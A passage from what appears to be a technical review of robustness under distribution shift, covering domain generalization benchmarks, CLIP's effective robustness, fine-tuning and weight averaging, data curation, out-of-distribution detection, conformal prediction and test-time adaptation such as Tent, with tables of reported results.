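| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
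| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Best of the other four | 67.1% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than 0.9 points under any tuning rule. Changing the rule moved ordinary training's score by 5.1 points, so a researcher who tuned a new method with the oracle and the baseline without it could report a large gain that came only from the tuning. Much of the 5.1-point shift came from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, changing the rule moved ordinary training's average by only 2.0 points.

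Ordinary training in DomainBed also did better than the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two. On Office-Home, for example, it reached 67.5%, while the best published result was 65.5%. The two researchers suspect that a larger network, random alterations to the training images and careful tuning explain the difference, and say that rival methods might gain from the same changes.

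### Hospitals, cameras and online comments

DomainBed's datasets include tasks such as recognising sketches after training on photographs, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question whether such tasks are realistic. The WILDS datasets contain shifts that arise in practice. Koh and colleagues tuned every method on validation data from domains absent from both the training and test data, such as an extra set of wildlife cameras. Ordinary training still had the highest score on eight of the ten datasets. The table shows five of them. The scores are accuracies, except for wildlife, where the F1 score combines missed and false detections and weights every species equally.

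| Task | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new cameras (F1) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images, new batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Land use, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The tumour scores varied by six to eight points between repeated runs, so their order is uncertain. The clear exception is toxic comments, a subpopulation shift of the kind Group DRO was designed for. Even there, Group DRO's 70.0% was far below the 92.2% that ordinary training averaged over all comments.

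When Koh and colleagues included some data from the test domains in training, accuracy rose from 32.3% to 48.6% on land use in the worst region and from 29.9% to 39.8% on cell images. Harder test images therefore don't explain all of the lost accuracy, and better methods have room to recover some of it.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, looked for the causes of such results by splitting a model's error in a new domain into parts. One part measures whether any classifier could separate the classes using the network's features, and another measures whether the trained classifier still works. On Coloured MNIST, most methods made the features alike across the training domains but not in the new one. On the tumour images, making the features alike across hospitals made them less informative about the new hospital's images. The researchers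 suggest keeping a rich set of features and adjusting only the classifier on top.

### Are the comparisons fair to these methods?

Supporters of invariance can object that many of these benchmarks are misspecified in the sense Salaudeen and colleagues describe. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe earlier work that distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a *correlation shift*, the link between a spurious feature and the label changes, as with colour in Coloured MNIST. In a *diversity shift*, the feature takes new values, as when a model trained on cartoons meets sketches. The earlier work found that methods that do well on one kind of shift tend to do poorly on the other. IRM targets correlation shift, but only one of DomainBed's seven datasets, Coloured MNIST, was built to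 have it.

The results on Coloured MNIST support the objection but also show a practical problem. The figures below are averages over the dataset's three domains, each held out of training in turn.

| Rule for choosing settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM beat ordinary training by nearly 12 points when the researchers could tune it on the hidden domain, and by at most about two when they couldn't. Tuning on validation images from the training domains tends to select settings that let the network use colour. Tuning on a left-out domain doesn't solve this. There are only three domains, so with one hidden for testing and one left out for tuning, IRM has a single domain to train on, and the colour's reliability doesn't vary within it.

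This is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings. A developer with enough labelled images from the new hospital to tune IRM could also use them to train the model. Setting aside one known hospital for tuning, as WILDS does, is more realistic, but it helps only if that hospital differs from the others in the way the new one will.

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, try to predict which method will suit a dataset, to avoid tuning on the target. They cite studies from 2020 to 2023 in which no single method beat ordinary training across datasets, and argue that different methods suit different shifts. They built many datasets with known mixtures of shifts, ran five methods on each, and trained a selector to recommend one from features such as the dataset's size and the strength of its spurious correlation. On new datasets, the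 selector's choices gave lower worst-group error than always using the same method. The five methods were ordinary training, Group DRO and three ways of rebalancing the data or adjusting for imbalance, so the result doesn't show when DANN, CORAL or IRM would be worth using. The selector also isn't guaranteed to work on shifts unlike those it was trained on.

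## How much robustness comes from more and more varied data?

Changing the training method without changing the dataset rarely helped models in new domains. The largest gains on natural distribution shifts came from changing the data. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Training makes each image's numbers more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a developer writes one caption per label, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the caption whose numbers are most similar to the photograph's. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because the developer supplies no labelled examples.

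### What made CLIP robust

The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as ResNet-101, an older network trained on ImageNet, but it did far better on photographs and drawings from other sources. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, most models lost about 12 points and CLIP lost 6. CLIP therefore had large effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what the ImageNet score predicts. The comparison slightly favors CLIP, because ImageNet was not its training distribution.

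Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, the mix of images, training on captions, using captions at test time, and the training loss. To isolate the effect of training on captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images, then trained one network on the images with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two networks had roughly the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's. Starting from CLIP's own text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

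Their next experiment removed almost all the language from training. They took 14.8 million captioned Flickr images, on which CLIP-style training produces robustness, and trained a network on the pictures alone. They then trained it to recognize ImageNet's classes using the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the full collection. Its effective robustness was similar to that of the CLIP model.

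The other possible causes explained little. Rewording the captions at test time raised effective robustness only when it also lowered accuracy, and CLIP-like losses gave little or none on ImageNet images. Miller and colleagues had already found that adding more data of the same kind didn't move models off the usual trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The remaining explanation was the mix of training images. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers gather varied images without paying people to label them.

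### Seeing the test domain in training

A model trained on varied data may do well on sketches because it has learned to generalise or because the data contained sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate these explanations. Earlier work had removed web images that closely resembled the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings and paintings.

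Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate natural photographs from renditions. At least 7.9% of the images in a collection of 200 million web images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs only, and it did noticeably worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

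A developer whose users upload sketches benefits from the gain whatever its source, but a hospital can't count on it if its scans look like nothing on the web. CLIP's developers reported that it did poorly on handwritten digits from MNIST, which resembled almost nothing in its training data. It read only 88% of them correctly, fewer than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. CLIP was also no more robust than ordinary ImageNet models to artificially corrupted images, according to *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024).

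### How fine-tuning erodes the gain

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to their own task by *fine-tuning* it, or continuing to train it on their data. This can reduce the model's robustness. When CLIP's developers fitted a new final layer to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that robustness declined after fine-tuning but remained significant.

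Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* why updating the whole network can do more damage than *linear probing*, which trains only the final layer. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already produced that feature. The final layer multiplies the feature by a number v, which starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0.

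Linear probing raises v to 1, which makes the model correct on every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and the feature's weights together. With very small steps, it stops when v is 0.786 and the weight on x₁ is 1.272, because their product is 1 and no training error remains. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because no training example involves x₂. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model therefore outputs 0.786 instead of 1.

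Starting full fine-tuning from the probed layer avoids this. In the example, v is already 1, so there is no error to correct and the feature stays intact. Kumar and colleagues tested the two-step method on ten shifts. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% in distribution and 59.3% out of distribution, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Probing first and then fine-tuning reached 85.7% and 68.9%.

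The advantage of probing over full fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features and a large distribution shift. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning did better both in and out of distribution. It also did better on two test sets built to closely replicate the training data.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT. Developers fine-tune the model as usual, then average each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

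θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁

θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, and α for the share given to θ₁. If α is 0.5 and fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, the final value is 0.4. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | Renditions | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 88.9% | 73.3% |
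| New final layer only | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 72.6% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| Averaged weights (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both of the models it was averaged from on every test in the table. On six further shifts, including satellite images from new regions and wildlife photographs from new cameras, averaged models scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than fine-tuned models, and they scored at most 0.3 points lower on the familiar data.

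Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives chance accuracy. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and stays in a region where weights between the original and fine-tuned ones also perform well. The method needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task.

Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Models trained with two different learning rates differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift, so a developer testing only on familiar data couldn't have told which was safer.

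Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the same averaging to language models that solve mathematics problems. The averaged models combined the varied answers of early training with the accuracy of later training, and reinforcement learning then brought them to higher accuracy with less data. These results are only indirect evidence about distribution shift.

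### Does scale still help?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available CLIP-style models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet and its worst-group accuracy on two datasets that test reliance on shortcuts. In CelebA, gender is a shortcut for hair colour. In UrbanCars, the task is to classify a car as urban or country, and both the background and a nearby object can mislead the model. The table gives rank correlations across the models.

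| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Bigger models were more accurate on ImageNet, but size was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. Where only model size varied, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. UrbanCars accuracy rose with size in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so size appears to give no dependable benefit there.

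Training data mattered more consistently. Models trained on a filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation. That claim is too strong because the averages cover different model designs, but their comparisons that varied only the dataset also favored curated data.

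Newer multimodal models, which answer questions about images, show a similar pattern. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) reports that moderately larger versions of three model families did much better on familiar images of celebrities and words, but not reliably better on images altered in unfamiliar ways.

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave 29,386 questions to each of 19 models and found types of question on which larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. With so many comparisons, some reversals would occur by chance, but 13 recurred across independently developed families. The study examined types of question and did not examine shifts from the training data.

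Evidence on text alone is older and mixed. Studies cited in the 2021 CLIP paper found that pretraining improved accuracy under distribution shift on sentiment analysis, but found little effective robustness on question answering. The later studies used images, so they don't settle whether scale still improves robustness in text-only language models.

### Augmentation and synthetic images

Developers who can't collect more data can use *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training examples, for instance with changed colours. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, created entirely new medical images with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. They trained the generator on labelled and unlabelled images, then used it to make equal numbers of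 images for each sex or hospital while keeping each disease as common as before. They trained the final classifier on both real and synthetic images.

On tumour slides, synthetic images plus colour changes improved accuracy at a new hospital by 48.5% relative to a model with no augmentation. The improvement over colour changes alone was 3.2%, so colour changes accounted for most of the gain. On chest X-rays from a different collection, synthetic images raised the average AUROC by 5.2% and cut the gap between men and women by 44.6%. These figures are relative, so a 5.2% gain would lift an AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.74.

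The largest gains came on skin images. With at most 100 training images from the less common sex, the classifier's sensitivity to three skin cancers rose by 63.5% in relative terms on Australian images, and the gap between the sexes shrank 7.5-fold. But the generator had trained on unlabelled images from the same Australian collection. The X-ray result is better evidence of performance at an unseen hospital, because there the generator was not trained on any images from the new source.

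Ktena and colleagues warn that a biased generator can pass on its bias, and that synthetic images complement real data collection but do not replace it. Ordinary augmentation can also widen the fairness gap, as combining standard alterations did on the skin images, even though it raised accuracy.

### When more patients make the model worse

Real data from other sources introduce their own distribution shift. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied intensive-care records from twelve American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 patients to the training set, either from another hospital or, as a control, from the same one, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group.

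Extra data often helped one group and hurt another. At one hospital, adding patients from any source improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, accuracy rose for white patients but sometimes fell for Black and "Other" patients, even when the added patients came from the same hospital. Some of these changes are noise, because some groups have very few test patients. At the hospital with the fewest Black patients, about six of the 400 test patients would be Black, so a changed result for one of them shifts that group's accuracy by about 17 points. The researchers averaged over five rounds of testing, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

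Tan and colleagues tried three ways to predict which data would help a group:

- Choose the hospital where the group forms the largest share of patients.
- Choose the hospital with the most patients from the group.
- Choose the hospital whose patients from the group look most like the target hospital's, judged by how poorly a classifier can tell them apart.

None of the three rules reliably predicted the change in accuracy. In one of the three types of model tested, all three worked for Black patients, but for no other group.

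The failure of balancing fits a theoretical result by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. They calculated accuracy for more than 100,000 mixes of four groups in a simplified model. Equal shares gave 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes, some far from equal, reached at least 91.8%.

### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues found a better predictor in how often the model flags people. For each group, they define

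mean discrepancy = | share of the group that the model flags − share that truly has the outcome |

If 10 of 100 patients have the outcome and the model flags 25, the discrepancy between the two rates is 0.15. At least 15 of the alarms must be false, so accuracy can't exceed 85%. In general, accuracy is at most 1 minus the discrepancy. Adding data from a hospital with sicker patients can raise the discrepancy by teaching the model to flag too many people in a healthier group.

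A low discrepancy doesn't guarantee accuracy. If 10 of 100 patients are ill, a model that misses all 10 and flags 10 healthy patients instead has a discrepancy of zero and an accuracy of 80%.

When adding data lowered a minority group's discrepancy, which is the difference between its false alarms and missed cases, accuracy for that group tended to rise. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest adding data from the hospital that reduces the discrepancy most. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because the error rate is the sum of the same two quantities. The rule also requires training a model with each candidate hospital's data and checking it on labelled patients from the target group, and a developer with those labels could measure accuracy directly.

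They also tested calibration, which adjusts a finished model's scores to match observed frequencies, using 200 patients held back from training. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy after adding the best, middling or worst hospital for each group.

| Added hospital | Black, uncalibrated | Black, calibrated | Other, uncalibrated | Other, calibrated | White, uncalibrated | White, calibrated |
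|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining data addition with calibration generally works best and also improves the worst cases. Their figures fully support this only for white patients. Calibration made the worst case worse for Black patients and much worse for "Other" patients. This may be because the 200 calibration patients came from the same mixture as the training data, and white patients were the majority at eleven of the twelve hospitals.

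They also report that choosing a good hospital matters more than calibrating. But they compared the best hospital without calibration to the worst hospital with it, and they identified the best one from the test results, which a developer choosing data in advance wouldn't have.

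## Can a deployed model recognise unfamiliar inputs or adapt to them?

Developers can't train for every hospital or camera, so some methods act after training. A detector flags unfamiliar inputs, an abstention rule passes uncertain cases to a person, and test-time adaptation adjusts the model to the new data. True labels are rarely available at that point, so most of these methods rely on the model's confidence. They work best when the model has low confidence in its wrong predictions, but a model that has learned a shortcut often makes wrong predictions with high confidence.

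### Scoring familiarity

A classifier's last layer produces one number, f, for each class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(f_y) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

The simplest detector takes the highest of these probabilities, the *maximum softmax probability*, and flags any input for which it falls below a threshold. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the *energy* instead:

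E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

Training tends to give familiar inputs low energy, so this detector flags inputs whose negative energy, −E, is too low. Maximum softmax probability and negative energy can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. Outputs of 10, 5 and 0 give a maximum softmax probability of 0.993, and so do outputs of 5, 0 and −5, but their negative energies are 10.0 and 5.0. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of everyday objects gave 100% confidence for a familiar photograph and 99% for a picture of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

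The usual measure of a detector is *FPR95*, its false positive rate when developers set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs. A "positive" here is a familiar input, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts by mistake. Some work treats unfamiliar inputs as the positives instead. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, measures how many normal inputs raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of the abnormal ones.

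Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs a detector misses when it correctly accepts 95% of familiar ones. At the lower rate, if 100 of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, the detector would flag 67 of them along with 495 familiar ones. People would have to review 562 alarms, of which about one in eight would be correct.

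These tests also define "unfamiliar" narrowly, as an image that belongs to none of the model's classes. A blurry X-ray from a new hospital still has a correct diagnosis, so it falls outside this definition. A detector's score on images of house numbers is weak evidence of whether the model will diagnose the X-ray correctly.

### Unfamiliar inputs that carry the shortcut

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with water or land backgrounds. They varied how often the background matched the bird, then tested the energy score on unfamiliar images, some showing empty water or land scenes and others showing unrelated subjects such as house numbers.

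| Training birds on the matching background | FPR95, empty water or land | FPR95, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The networks classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds. A detector that relies on a network's outputs is unlikely to reject such an image, because the feature that causes the error also makes the network's confidence high.

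The shortcut doesn't explain the whole gap between the columns, though. In the first row the background and the bird are uncorrelated, and the detector still missed 60% of the empty scenes, probably because they look like the training photographs with the bird removed. The results for empty scenes varied by about 12 to 13 points between runs. The clearest effect of the shortcut is in the last column, where a stronger link between bird and background made even unrelated images harder to detect.

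Some detectors use the model's internal features instead of its outputs, and measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. In the 70% setting, one such detector reduced FPR95 on unrelated images to 0.8%, but only to 69.4% on the empty scenes.

### What newer detectors achieve

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, designed SPROD, a detector for images that carry a shortcut. It averages the features of each class into a *prototype*, a typical example of the class. It then finds the training images that lie closer to another class's prototype than to their own and gives them separate prototypes. It scores a new image by its distance to the nearest prototype. This would keep waterbirds on land from distorting the prototype for waterbirds on water.

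SPROD's average FPR95 over five datasets was 49.1%, compared with 88.4% for maximum softmax probability and 58.4% for the next-best detector. SPROD missed 4.7% of the empty scenes on Waterbirds, but 93.7% of the bald men in a CelebA test where the classes were hair colours. The next-best detector, which measures the distance to the nearest training images, missed 4.8% on Waterbirds, so SPROD's extra prototypes added almost nothing there. Fine-tuning the network on the Waterbirds data generally made detection worse.

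Inputs that closely resemble a known class remain difficult even without a planned shortcut. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set of things outside its 1,000 classes, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. They paired one strong classifier with 21 detectors. The best detector for each set had an FPR95 of 1.2% to 48.2% on 11 standard sets and 65.0% on the new one. The new set represents the hard cases, because it consists of near misses that had fooled human labellers.

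Models that link images with text were better at recognising unfamiliar images when researchers gave them names of things outside the 1,000 classes. The best FPR95 was about 51% when a language model generated names closely related to each class, and it fell to 6.0% when the researchers supplied the true names of the objects in the photographs. The networks could tell the objects apart, but nobody can list in advance everything a deployed model will be shown.

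Detectors also miss unfamiliar objects that a person would easily tell apart from the familiar ones. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a test with 3.1 million images, the detector with the best average score accepted 90.6% of wood pellet images as familiar on a task about almonds, when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar images (FPR95).

### Abstaining with conformal prediction

A model can abstain whenever its confidence is below some threshold, but an arbitrary threshold comes with no known error rate. *Conformal prediction* chooses the threshold from cases with known answers. Instead of one answer, the model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, use a standard version to predict deaths in intensive care. With nine patients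 and a target of 80%, it works like this:

1. Take nine patients with known diagnoses whose data played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Score each patient as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80.
3. Multiply the target by one more than the number of patients and round up: 0.8 × 10 = 8. The threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60.
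4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

If the model gives a new patient a 90% probability of being ill, the prediction set contains only "ill". At 55%, it contains both "ill" and "healthy", so the model abstains and a doctor decides.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the ten patients (nine old and one new) are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. The argument works for any model, although a poor one will abstain more often.

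The 80% is an average over all patients, including those for whom the model abstains by giving a set that contains both diagnoses. Such a set can't be wrong, so if the model abstains for 50 patients in 100, all 20 permitted errors could fall on the other 50. The error rate would then be 40% among the answers that a doctor might act on.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the threshold covers 90% of healthy patients and 50% of ill ones. If a quarter of patients are ill, total coverage is 80%. In a hospital where half are ill, it falls to 70%, even if the disease looks the same and the model hasn't changed. This drop would not be visible in the model's output.

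### Testing a conformal guarantee on medical summaries

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied a related method to medical summaries written by a language model. Their system flags sentences that the patient's record may not support. A second language model scores the support for each sentence, and the system flags every sentence at or below a threshold. It uses the lowest threshold that satisfies

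(n × observed failure rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 15%

Here n is the number of calibration documents, and a failure is a summary with at least one unsupported sentence that the system didn't flag. With 350 documents, the rule allows 51 failures. A separate check looks for important sentences in the record that the summary left out, and is designed to miss at most 15% of them on average.

When the calibration and test documents came from the same dataset, the failure rate for unsupported sentences was between 5.7% and 12.8% on all five datasets. Bedi and colleagues then calibrated the check for omissions on one dataset and tested it on another. The failure rate stayed within the 15% target for 19 of the 20 dataset pairs and reached 15.5% for the other. For unsupported sentences, calibrating on short documents and testing on long ones raised the failure rate to 17.5% on one dataset, probably because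 longer documents have more places for an error.

These failures are small, but the test was easier than it looks. The check for omissions uses a more cautious rule, which kept its error rate well below the target on its own data, so the rate could rise on other datasets and still meet the target. On the three datasets with the longest documents, the check also highlighted 62–72% of the record, so a doctor would still have to read most of it. Thresholds carried over from another dataset kept the error rate low but did not keep the workload efficient.

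The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the calibration labels, which came from a language model. When the researchers planted label errors that matched the scoring model's mistakes, the failure rate for unsupported sentences reached 27% on one dataset. Withholding whole summaries, the more common form of abstention, also met the target but rejected 28–84% of them, including many with no unsupported sentences.

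### Does abstaining help every group?

A coverage guarantee can hold overall while one group gets less protection. A study by You and colleagues calibrated models to a 90% coverage target and compared patients with and without a particular measurement on record. With one threshold for all patients, coverage in the worse of the two groups was off target by 2.9 to 8.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model and dataset. Separate thresholds for each group reduced this gap in all six comparisons, typically by 1.9 points.

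Much of that gain disappeared when they examined 82 hospitals individually instead of pooling their patients, and it reversed for one of the three models. Pooling lets coverage that is too low in one hospital cancel coverage that is too high in another. The groups in this study reflect how hospitals record data, so the results don't measure differences by race or sex.

When a model relies on a shortcut, a confidence threshold can also lower the overall error rate while barely helping on unusual cases, which is easy to miss unless somebody checks each group. Suppose a model makes 90 errors on 900 common cases and 40 errors on 100 unusual ones. Its confidence falls below the threshold on 100 of the common cases, including 60 of the errors, but on only 10 of the unusual cases, including 5 of the errors. If it abstains on all of these, its error rate on the remaining cases falls from 13.0% to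 7.3% overall. The rate falls from 10% to 3.8% on common cases, but only from 40% to 38.9% on unusual ones.

### Adapting by reducing uncertainty

Instead of flagging an unfamiliar input, a system can change the model to suit it. The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. It needs neither the original training data nor any new labels. Its objective is to reduce the *entropy* of the model's predictions:

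H = −Σ p(y) × log p(y)

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For two classes, it is 0.69 when the probabilities are equal, 0.33 when they are 90% and 10%, and 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. More confident predictions are usually more accurate, so Tent uses confidence as a proxy for correctness.

Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature x to γ × (x − μ)/σ + β. For every batch of new images, it does two things:

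1. It recalculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the batch, replacing the values from training. If fog makes every image paler, this removes much of the change.
2. It predicts the labels, then adjusts γ and β by one small gradient step that lowers the average entropy. The adjustment affects the next batch.

On a set of small images with severe artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating μ and σ alone cut it to 17.3%, so the entropy step accounted for only 3 of the 26.5 percentage points of improvement. On corrupted ImageNet images, the error rate was 44.0% with Tent and 49.9% with recalculation alone.

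Tent can also make a model less accurate. It raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained to read handwritten digits was given photographs of house numbers. Most of the model's predictions were already wrong, and Tent increased its confidence in them. Tent also does little to correct a model that makes confident predictions from a shortcut, because a prediction made with 99% confidence has almost no entropy left to remove.

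### Why adaptation collapses

A model can reach zero entropy by assigning every image to the same class with complete confidence, whatever the images show. Tent guards against this by updating a few shared parameters on whole batches, which works if each batch is large and varied.

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify three conditions that often occur in real streams of data and make Tent unstable: small batches, an unbalanced mix of classes, and several kinds of shift at once. One cause is that Tent recalculates the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) from each batch. If a batch contains only camels, these values reflect the camels instead of the new camera, and normalising with them removes information that identifies the animal. Under any of the three conditions, adapting can fail to improve the model's accuracy or even reduce it.

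Networks whose normalisation doesn't depend on the batch are more stable, but Niu and colleagues found that they can also end up predicting a single class when the shift is severe. They trace this partly to a few noisy images that cause very large updates, and their method skips such images. Adaptation can fail under natural changes as well as artificial corruption. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) reports that, on satellite images that change over the years, some methods fell almost to random guessing with the smallest batches. When the mix of classes changed too, Tent and three other methods still did worse than the unadapted model.

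Newer methods perform considerably better. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports error rates for a more recent type of network on severely corrupted ImageNet images: 55.8% without adaptation, 51.0% with Tent and 36.1% with the paper's own method. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports 59.55% accuracy with one image at a time, more than 10 points above Tent.

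Amar and Lindenbaum keep a record of the latest 1,024 predictions, adjust them so that every class appears about equally often, and train the model on the adjusted predictions. This prevented collapse in all their runs, including some with unbalanced streams. But in many real populations the classes are not equally common, as in a general practice where 2% of patients are ill. When only 50 of the 1,000 classes appeared in a long stream, the existing method EATA reduced the error rate from 51.2% to 44.2% as the model adapted. With the balancing rule added, the rate fell only from 51.6% to 48.7%.

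The speed of adaptation matters at least as much as the method. When Amar and Lindenbaum raised Tent's learning rate to 320 times the best setting, it collapsed in all three runs, and its error rate on uncorrupted images reached 97.1%. Few developers would choose a rate that extreme, but finding the best setting takes labelled data from the new stream, and Tent is meant for situations where there are no labels. In one unbalanced stream, the balancing rule cut errors at high and medium speeds but increased them slightly at low speed, where the model was already stable.

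### Monitoring without labels

Adaptation can fail silently, so some systems check for collapse and undo it. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) keeps one representative of each class and restores the original weights when the model assigns more than a quarter of these representatives to the same class. Amar and Lindenbaum track the *effective number of classes*, the exponential of the entropy of the average prediction. It equals 1,000 if the model uses 1,000 classes equally and 1 if it uses only one. A fall can mean either that the model is collapsing or that the stream contains fewer classes.

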